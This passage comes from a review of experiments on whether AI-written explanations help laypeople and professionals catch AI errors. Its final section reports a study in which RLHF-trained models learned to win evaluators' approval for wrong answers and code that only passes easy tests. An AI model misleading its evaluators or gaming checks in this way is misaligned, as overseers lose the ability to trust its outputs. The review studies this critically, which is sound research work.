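| Classification and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Classification and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Some people apparently noticed that something was wrong, because participants followed the advice significantly less often with incorrect explanations than with correct ones. Since the advice was always right, this scepticism lowered their accuracy. Most people still followed the advice, about as often as those who saw no explanation.

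People who had seen incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than those who had seen only the classification (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). But their descriptions were not significantly worse than those of people who had seen correct explanations (p = 0.104) or had no AI at all. Only the comparison with correct explanations isolates the effect of the errors, so the evidence that incorrect explanations damage people's understanding is suggestive at best.

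The evidence that incorrect explanations damage people's ability to do the task is even weaker. People who had seen correct explanations scored about 9 points higher afterwards than those who had seen incorrect ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Judging by the reported improvements, they had already been about 7 points ahead before the AI was involved. Both groups improved, by 13.7 points with correct explanations and 11.2 with incorrect ones.

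*Don't be Fooled* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, presents this result as support for the researchers' hypothesis. In the published version, they say the data don't support the hypothesis, although the abstract still refers to "impaired procedural knowledge".

The incorrect explanations contained errors about architecture, but that doesn't necessarily make them unfaithful. A model can reach the right answer through a mistaken belief about buildings and report that belief accurately, in which case readers would learn how the model reasoned but also pick up its mistake.

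### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan studied the more dangerous case, in which a convincing explanation supports a wrong answer. They showed 205 people 40 academic questions each, with an AI's answer and explanation for every question. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they mainly based that rating on, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

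| | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Trust based on own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

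According to the abstract, people reported "nearly identical trust" in both kinds of explanation. That is true only of the first row, which covers about 65% of the ratings. Across all the ratings, people trusted right answers about 0.4 points more than wrong ones.

The first row may also understate how often people notice wrong answers. People named the basis for their trust after seeing the answer, so someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably have said they relied on their own knowledge. Their low rating would then count in the second row, leaving the first row with people who hadn't noticed the error.

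Still, the differences between questions fit the earlier evidence that people are misled most when they can't check an answer. Participants trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more, by 0.20 points, on hard ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and business. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in these fields can sound factual and authoritative. Participants were better at recognising errors in mathematics, politics and law.

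Younger people and those with less formal education distinguished least between right and wrong answers. The gap in trust was 0.14 points for people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 for the small group aged 65 and over. It was 0.19 for people without a degree and a little under 0.6 for those with a bachelor's or master's degree. Some participants came from a university, so many of the youngest were probably students without a degree yet, and the age and education patterns may partly reflect the same people. The researchers also treated each person's ratings as independent, which makes these differences look more certain than they are.

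Fan and colleagues also count people who strongly trusted AI from the start among the most vulnerable. These people were too trusting overall, and their average trust in wrong answers was 4.61, higher than other people's. But they were good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average trust in right answers was 5.78, which is 1.17 points higher and a larger gap than in any of the age or education groups.

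The experiment can't show how much trust the explanations created, because every answer came with one. The researchers had also discarded the least convincing explanations, so readers of ordinary explanations may notice more errors. The experiment measured ratings, so it's unclear whether people who rated a wrong answer 4.5 out of 7 would have acted on it.

### Testing the model and its readers together

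Experiments on models show that their explanations often leave out causes of the model's output, and people often accept misleading explanations in reader experiments. Few studies have measured both faithfulness and readers' reactions, so the evidence that unfaithful explanations mislead people is mostly indirect.

Fan and colleagues had a language model justify whichever answer they gave it, right or wrong. The model hadn't chosen any of these answers, so none of its explanations could be a faithful account of how it had chosen them. Comparing right and wrong answers therefore doesn't measure the effect of faithfulness. Palod and colleagues came closer to measuring that effect by comparing a model's own traces with another model's explanations, but they didn't test whether the traces were faithful.

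A better experiment would start with answers that a model actually chose, some right and some wrong, and the explanations it gave for them. Researchers would use hints or edits to find which explanations left out an important cause. They would then show all the answers and explanations to people who didn't know the results of these tests, and count how often people accepted the answers. If people rejected more wrong answers when the explanations were faithful, and accepted at least as many right ones, making explanations more faithful would also make them more legible.

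That may not happen. A faithful account of Gemma's mistake would mention the names "max" and "min", which would help a developer fix the model and might make a reader suspicious. But the reader would still have to work through the formula to find the correct range.

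## What pooled analyses of many studies find

Most experiments on explanations are too small to detect modest effects, and their results conflict. Meta-analyses average the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To combine results from different tasks, they usually convert each result into a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of individual scores. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means one group was 5 points more accurate on average.

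### What explanations add to a prediction

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles in which people chose between predefined answers, with or without an AI's help. The analysis kept only experiments that gave different people different kinds of support, since people who try several kinds in turn may carry over what they learned. Positive numbers favour the groups that saw explanations:

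| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and explanations, compared with no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Predictions and explanations, compared with predictions alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| The same, in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

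The first row, based on 4,589 participants, mostly reflects the value of the predictions. The second row, based on 7,706, measures only what the explanations added. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, as is typical in these experiments, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about one point.

Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers described how they randomly assigned participants and whether they later excluded many of them. The gain was largest in the four studies at high risk. Without those four, it fell to 0.07 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Haag also calls the gain in the middle group significant, although its interval includes zero.

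The 17 studies at low risk of bias make a large average effect of explanations unlikely in either direction. If explanations typically lowered people's accuracy by several points, these studies should have shown it. They don't rule out a small benefit, because their interval includes 0.09 as well as zero.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The gain over predictions alone was 0.11 for explanations that showed which facts or words mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag concludes that the type doesn't systematically affect performance. That conclusion is too strong because the estimates for examples and counterfactuals are very imprecise. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21.

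These categories may also be the wrong ones. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it lets people verify the answer, which can differ between explanations of the same type. Haag couldn't test whether the explanations' validity or the AI's accuracy mattered, because too few studies reported these factors or the factors varied too little.

An earlier analysis found a similar average but shows how much individual results can vary. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) analyzed only nine articles, and only some of those compared predictions with and without explanations. In these, explanations added an average of 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The researchers also estimated that the true effect in another such study would probably fall between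 −0.59 and 0.74. If the standard deviation were 10 points, that range would run from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 7.

Results sometimes differed between tasks even when the method of explanation was the same. In two experiments by Yasmeen Alufaisan and colleagues, the AI gave a simple rule to explain each prediction. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, people who also saw the rules were less accurate at predicting whether defendants would reoffend (60.0% compared with 63.9%) but more accurate at predicting people's incomes (73% compared with 70%), although the income difference could easily be due to chance.

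On average, then, the explanations in these studies didn't ruin people's accuracy or improve it much. The pooled results don't support the claim that explanations make people less accurate. Some explanations may still help a lot, as the highlighted routes did in large mazes, and others may do real harm.

### What average accuracy can hide

A small average gain doesn't show that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an explanation makes people more willing to accept every answer, whether right or wrong. If there are only two possible answers, then

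change in accuracy = (2 × the AI's accuracy − 1) × change in acceptance

If an AI is right 75% of the time and an explanation raises acceptance of its right and wrong answers alike by 2 percentage points, accuracy rises by 1 point, about as much as in Haag's analysis. An explanation that made people accept 1% more of the right answers and reject 1% more of the wrong ones would also raise accuracy by 1 point. Only the second explanation improves error detection, but both would look the same in a meta-analysis of accuracy.

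Some of the studies that Schemmer and colleagues pooled contain such offsetting changes. Samuel Carton and colleagues asked people to identify toxic comments on social media and highlighted the passages that a model classified as toxic. Accuracy was 52.5% without highlights and between 51.8% and 52.6% with the various types of highlights. But people with highlights tended to miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. In Jasper van der Waa and colleagues' study of insulin doses, explanations made people follow the AI's advice significantly more often, whether or not it was right, but did not significantly change their performance.

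More studies now report results separately for right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A meta-analysis of these separate results could show whether explanations improve error detection on average. Haag's meta-analysis can't show this because it used only overall accuracy.

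Accuracy also doesn't measure how much people think they understand. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction and then its explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%, compared with 49.8% before they saw it). A pooled analysis of accuracy would show almost no effect from this explanation.

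Explanations might still increase trust. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call this moderate, but it means that differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

The analysis also has serious flaws. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies, yet they count 30 studies that used qualitative methods, and some of their statistics are inconsistent with each other. A correlation doesn't establish that explanations caused the trust. Even a reliable estimate wouldn't show whether the trust was justified, because people can also come to trust wrong answers more. The result is best read as weak evidence that explanations and trust tend to go together.

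### People and AI, compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used a more demanding standard, comparing people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse than this standard by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), although they did better than people alone by 0.64.

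Much depended on which of the two was better to begin with. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46. One of the pooled studies used the same procedure for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

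Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. This would fit the experiments in which people failed to catch errors on problems they could not solve or check themselves.

Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Together they performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.25 when the AI explained its output and by 0.21 when it didn't, so explanations did not cause the loss. The gains over people alone were also similar, at 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without.

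The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it mostly compares different studies. The studies with explanations may have used harder tasks or better models than those without, which could hide a benefit or a harm. Haag compared groups that did the same task with the same AI in the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations, but an average effect near zero is a poor reason to stop looking for the kinds that work.

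Nearly all the studies in these analyses predate current language models. The studies in Haag's analysis run to 2024. The explanations are mostly highlights, lists of facts, similar examples and counterfactuals. The average effect of explanations written by language models could be better or worse.

A newer analysis covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone.

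In this newer collection, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is more encouraging than the 2024 result, but the researchers call the comparison exploratory and warn that it doesn't establish a cause. These gains were also larger when the AI was better than the people, and in that case an explanation could help just by making people accept more of the AI's answers. The analysis doesn't separately count how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The extracted data may also contain errors, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI agent checked more.

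### Learning from explanations with outcome feedback

People in most of these experiments never found out which of the AI's answers were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and recorded what opportunities each gave people to learn. In a typical experiment, people made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice and without being told the right answer after each decision. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any conditions with this feedback.

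Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without it. As before, the figures compare people working with the AI to the better of the two alone. The intervals are Bayesian ones, which should contain the true average with 95% probability if the statistical model is right:

| Results included | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
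| Only those with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Explanations were associated with clear losses when there was no feedback and with a gain when there was. The gain is tentative because its interval includes zero and it is based on only 24 results. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Explanations and feedback on the right answers might work together, because feedback can show people which kinds of explanation tend to accompany errors. In a hypothetical example, an AI judges film reviews and highlights the words behind each verdict. It is right in 57 of the 60 cases where it highlights comments on the plot, but in only 22 of the 40 where it highlights comments on the special effects. Both kinds of highlight look equally sensible to people who never learn the right answers. With feedback, people can notice that the AI often goes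 wrong when it relies on special effects, and can then read those reviews more carefully themselves.

People would need both the highlights and the feedback. With feedback alone, they would learn that the AI is right about 79% of the time, but not which verdicts to doubt. With both, they could use the highlights to sort the cases and the feedback to learn how reliable the AI is in each group. The explanation could therefore help even when it doesn't let people directly verify the AI's answer about a particular review.

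This takes time, though, because in 30 such reviews people would see the AI make only about six mistakes, and they would have to connect most of them to the same kind of highlight. It also works only if the pattern is stable and somebody knows the right answers. Berger and colleagues add that feedback is less useful when it is delayed or unreliable. They could follow people's decisions over time in only three studies, and found that people learned to agree with a better AI only when they had informative signals. That is useful, but it isn't the same as learning to spot the AI's mistakes.

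None of the 74 papers randomly gave feedback to some people and not others, so the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons, such as an easier task or people and an AI that were closer in ability. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time accounting for one other characteristic of the studies, and the effects kept the same direction. This makes it less likely that any one of those characteristics explains the result, but several could explain it together, as could differences between studies that nobody recorded.

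Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews, part of the 2024 collection, shows how such a comparison can mislead. People who got both highlights and outcome feedback did better than either people or the AI alone, but people who got the same feedback without highlights did just as well.

The loss of 0.31 is measured against the better of the person and the AI working alone, not against people who saw the same predictions without explanations, so it doesn't show that adding explanations lowered people's performance by that amount. Haag made the second comparison and found a slight gain from explanations. Most of Haag's studies probably didn't provide feedback, since Berger and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6 of 124 studies did. If explanations without feedback usually did serious harm, Haag's average should have been negative.

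Berger and colleagues count 172 results with explanations. They say they took this classification from the 2024 analysis, but that analysis counts 142, and the difference is unexplained.

Outside this collection, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports two experiments that varied both feedback and whether people could see how the model worked. Feedback produced the largest and most reliable increase in how far people moved their estimates towards the AI's. Seeing how the model worked had a modest effect, which depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Feedback can therefore change reliance, but moving towards the AI's estimate helps people only when that estimate is better than their own. To test Berger and colleagues' idea, researchers would also have to measure whether people given both explanations and feedback rejected more of the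 AI's wrong answers on new cases without rejecting more of its right ones.

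## Studies of professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were laypeople with little at stake. Professionals might be harder to mislead, because they know their field and have more to lose from a bad decision. Some studies support this, but in others a persuasive explanation swayed experts about as much as laypeople.

### Screening entries to an MIT competition

MIT Solve holds yearly competitions for socially useful ventures, with up to $1 million in funding. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on its 2024 global health challenge. They had 228 screeners read a total of 48 real entries and decide which were good enough for the next round. The rubric included both objective criteria, which concern facts, and subjective ones.

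Lane and colleagues randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: screening without AI, seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or seeing the recommendation with a written rationale. They describe the rationales as plausible narratives, not as insights into how GPT-4 had reached its recommendation.

Screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it came with a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. This is consistent with the idea that people resist an explanation only when they can check it. A screener can check a factual claim against the application, but has no similar way to check whether an idea is original.

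The effects were the same for the 72 experts as for the 156 volunteers from the wider community. However, "expert" meant an employee, financial sponsor or reviewer of MIT Solve, who may know the competition well but know little about medicine. The result therefore shows only that familiarity with the programme did not protect people from these effects.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the paper, covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation, and the effect was strongest when it recommended rejection. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the newest version from August 2026, reports 54% agreement among people who never saw the recommendation and roughly 75% among those who did, with or without a rationale. Rationales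 therefore can't have raised overall compliance much. They mostly made people more willing to follow recommendations to reject.

To judge whether this made decisions worse, the researchers had four experts evaluate the entries, since a competition entry has no given right answer. They counted a screener's decision as wrong when it differed from the panel's. This is a sensible benchmark, but it measures agreement with experts, not whether a venture later succeeded. Lane and colleagues point out that the quality of a creative idea can be hard to judge even after someone has carried it out.

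By this benchmark, rationales led screeners to reject substantially more entries that the panel would have advanced, and to advance fewer that the panel would have rejected. ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, an interview with co-author Charles Ayoubi, reports how often screeners overruled GPT-4 when it recommended rejecting an entry that the experts rated highly. They did so 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40% if they also saw a rationale. The study had only 48 entries in total, so these figures may depend on a handful of them.

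Part of the effect is a shift towards rejection. This is harmful in an early round, because nobody looks at rejected entries again, whereas later rounds can still remove weak ones. The same shift might be welcome in fraud detection, where missing a bad case is the worse mistake.

In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers reported that screeners in both AI groups made better decisions overall than people working alone. In the newest version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, they report an improvement only for screeners who saw recommendations without rationales. They did not find in either version that adding a rationale improved decisions.

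### Chest X-rays with text, heat maps or both

In medicine, researchers can usually establish the right answer more firmly. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI that suggested a finding for each one, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. For one set of 20 X-rays, participants saw no explanation. For the other three sets, they saw a sentence or so of text, a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI, or both. The researchers doubled the pay of the top fifth of participants.

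Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. These ratings were separate from whether the AI's suggestion was right, because an explanation can describe a real shadow accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly.

Accuracy averaged over all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw text with a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. When the AI was wrong and its explanation was one of the more accurate ones, participants who saw text were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation.

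Text explanations also helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor, because people agreed with the AI anyway. Text therefore mainly increased how often they agreed, as it did for lay readers in earlier experiments. Overall agreement was modestly higher with text, at 67.3% compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

The combination of text and heat map raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when good explanations accompanied right suggestions and bad ones accompanied wrong suggestions. A doctor can compare the text with the highlighted region and both with the X-ray, which may be how participants noticed errors. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the correctness of the suggestion, the combination seemed to lower accuracy by 3.9 points (p = 0.06).

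A doctor can't tell in advance which situation applies. Whether the combination helps in a hospital depends on how often a model gives bad reasons for bad advice. The experiment can't show how often that happens, because the researchers picked cases to cover the whole range of explanation quality evenly.

Participants' preferences were unreliable. They ranked the text-only system best and the heat-map system worst, below the one that gave no explanations. They also thought the heat-map system was 17% less accurate than the text system, although the same model had made all the suggestions. Explanations also slowed them down. They took an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 42.8 seconds with text. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) investigates this slowdown, along with accuracy, among ophthalmologists.

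### A flaw in plain sight

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice that a model was systematically wrong, unlike Kayser and colleagues' model, which made ordinary mistakes. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read descriptions of nine patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and assessed three possible diagnoses per patient. For the two patients they assessed without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time.

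*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that a standard AI model that explained its predictions raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 points. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm, even though they made the flaw visible. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

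So an explanation that reveals a model's flaw may not help even a trained reader. Low bone density is irrelevant to whether someone has pneumonia, and a clinician who thought about the highlighted region would probably realise this. But a highlight only marks a place on the image. The reader has to work out what the model detected there, decide that it doesn't matter, and then discount a prediction that may look reasonable. People who priced apartments with a fully visible formula failed in much the same way when it counted too many bathrooms.

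### Family doctors compared with the public

The best-known evidence that expertise does protect people is in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. An AI suggested an answer and was right on 10 of every 12 images. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4.

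| What the public saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Because there were only two possible answers, this means written explanations raised agreement with the AI by 4.8 points when it was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong, compared with the prediction alone. They gave the largest gain in overall accuracy (7.7 points, versus 4.8 for the prediction alone) only because the AI was usually right.

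The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list to choose from. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7 with written explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

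That conclusion goes beyond the data. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower accuracy much. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has been misled, but still scores zero. Measuring error detection here would require counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer.

The researchers compared the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. They classed participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found more such people among the students. This measure has a similar weakness. Each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, and someone who ignored the AI but didn't recognise those diseases would also count as deferential. More students may have been classed as deferential simply because they knew less.

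The result on confidence is more convincing. Physicians' confidence was more strongly correlated with their accuracy when they saw written explanations (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). This held even when the AI was wrong, whereas other kinds of support weakened the correlation in those cases. The explanations didn't improve accuracy, but they seem to have given physicians a better idea of when to doubt themselves. This could help in practice, because a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order a test or ask a colleague.

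Even physicians may defer too readily to an AI if they see its answer early. Among physicians given written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came before their own first decision than when it came afterwards. The order did not affect final accuracy, so the finding is a reason for caution more than a demonstrated harm.

### Radiologists who saw the steps

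Written explanations seem to have improved experts' decisions in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave each of them 20 published cases, with a short description and at least one scan, and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The other three had advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

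| Format of the advice | GPT-4's diagnoses that were right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis explained step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the steps were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a largely unexplained diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column does not support this, since both groups followed wrong advice about equally often.

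The gain must have come mostly from correct advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, instead of 15. That extra case could in principle account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Radiologists were also more likely to follow a correct diagnosis when it came with flawed step-by-step reasoning (94.0%) than with an equally flawed brief explanation (81.2%). This helped them here, but it looks more like persuasion than careful checking of the reasoning.

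The researchers tried to remove the effect of differences in GPT-4's accuracy between formats. The step-by-step format kept its advantage over the largely unexplained diagnosis (p = 0.016) in a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. Radiologists scored 94.0% with them, 89.6% with the largely unexplained diagnosis and 95.8% with the ranked list. Dropping cases makes an effect harder to detect, so the benefit may be real, but it is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

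The ranked list was poor at exposing errors. This is surprising because doctors routinely weigh several diagnoses, and because lay readers in earlier experiments became more sceptical when they saw arguments for both sides. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. GPT-4's first choice was also wrong more often in this format, and those mistakes may have been harder to spot.

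### Knowing when to hand over the task

All these studies attached explanations to particular answers. Von Zahn and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, instead explained in advance how a model worked in general, and found a clear benefit. They asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of apartments, and 200 finance and insurance professionals to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Participants could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. They did not see the AI's answers until the end and received no feedback along the way.

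Before starting, a randomly chosen group saw charts showing how each fact, such as an apartment's size, affected the AI's predictions, along with three examples. Their confidence then matched their actual performance more closely than it did for people who saw no explanation. They also delegated more often and made better choices about which tasks to delegate.

The benefit arose mainly when the AI's logic differed from the participants' own. In the paper's hypothetical example, a loan officer learns that a model gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client, which the officer had thought unimportant. The officer may conclude "perhaps I'm not so good at judging new applicants" and leave those to the AI. The explanations reduced overconfidence in this way, without changing how participants solved the tasks or improving their understanding of the AI.

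These professionals saw no argument for a particular answer, so the experiment avoids the main danger in the other studies. But it doesn't test error detection, because someone who delegates a task accepts whatever the AI produces. Losing confidence after learning that a model's reasoning differs from one's own is useful only if the model is right where the person is wrong. A loan officer who deferred to a biased model for the same reason would make worse decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that explanations could foster overreliance if they pushed confidence out of line with ability.

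### What the experts could check

General expertise doesn't predict whether AI explanations help professionals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when heat maps were added. The further gain from the heat maps was not significant. The neurosurgeons were already good at the task, which left little room for the heat maps to improve their accuracy.

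In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, 87 optometrists decided which patients needed an urgent referral for glaucoma. They were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with an AI that scored 80% by itself. Adding explanations didn't improve their performance and made them less sure when to trust the AI. Post-hoc explanations also increased their reliance on its wrong advice.

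Having independent evidence to check the AI's reasons against seems to matter more. The doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study could check a sentence and a heat map against the X-ray, and the MIT Solve screeners could check a factual objection against the application. Explanations swayed the screeners most on matters of opinion, where GPT-4's rationale supplied the judgment they were supposed to make. But having the evidence isn't enough if using it takes an extra step of interpretation, as it did for the clinicians with the biased model.

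The effect of real stakes remains largely untested. In the medical studies, no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A doctor responsible for the outcome might read an explanation more critically, or might rely on it as a justification.

Software engineers who review AI-written code would be good subjects for a study, because they can often run the code instead of trusting a description of it. Researchers could plant bugs in some changes, attach an AI-written explanation to a random half of all the changes, and count how many faulty and sound changes the reviewers approve. If independent evidence protects experts, the explanations should do the least harm where reviewers have good tests to run.

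## Experiments in which the explainer is more capable than the judge

The less a judge knows about a problem, the more the judge has to rely on the AI system's account of its answer. Whether that account exposes mistakes or hides them may depend on what the developer rewarded during training. Researchers have tried rewarding models for winning people's approval, getting the right answer, writing solutions that a weaker model can check, and winning an argument against another model.

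### Training for approval

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this training rewards the model for writing such answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models learn to exploit these rating mistakes.

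One task was to answer questions about passages several thousand words long. A small language model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had only three minutes to judge the answer, though they could consult the passage. The other task was programming. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and they were paid more for correct judgments.

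For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' preferences between pairs of responses. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
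|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more often correct after training than before. If correctness didn't change at all, the first two columns of figures show where the extra approval went, because

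change in approval = change in wrong outputs approved + change in right outputs approved

change in errors = change in wrong outputs approved − change in right outputs approved

In the three setups, evaluators approved about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong outputs per 100 outputs. They approved about 5 fewer correct outputs per 100 in the first setup, and that number hardly changed in the other two. A merely persuasive explanation would have raised approvals of both wrong and correct outputs. When the reward was based on judgments of arguments, evaluators did worse than chance.

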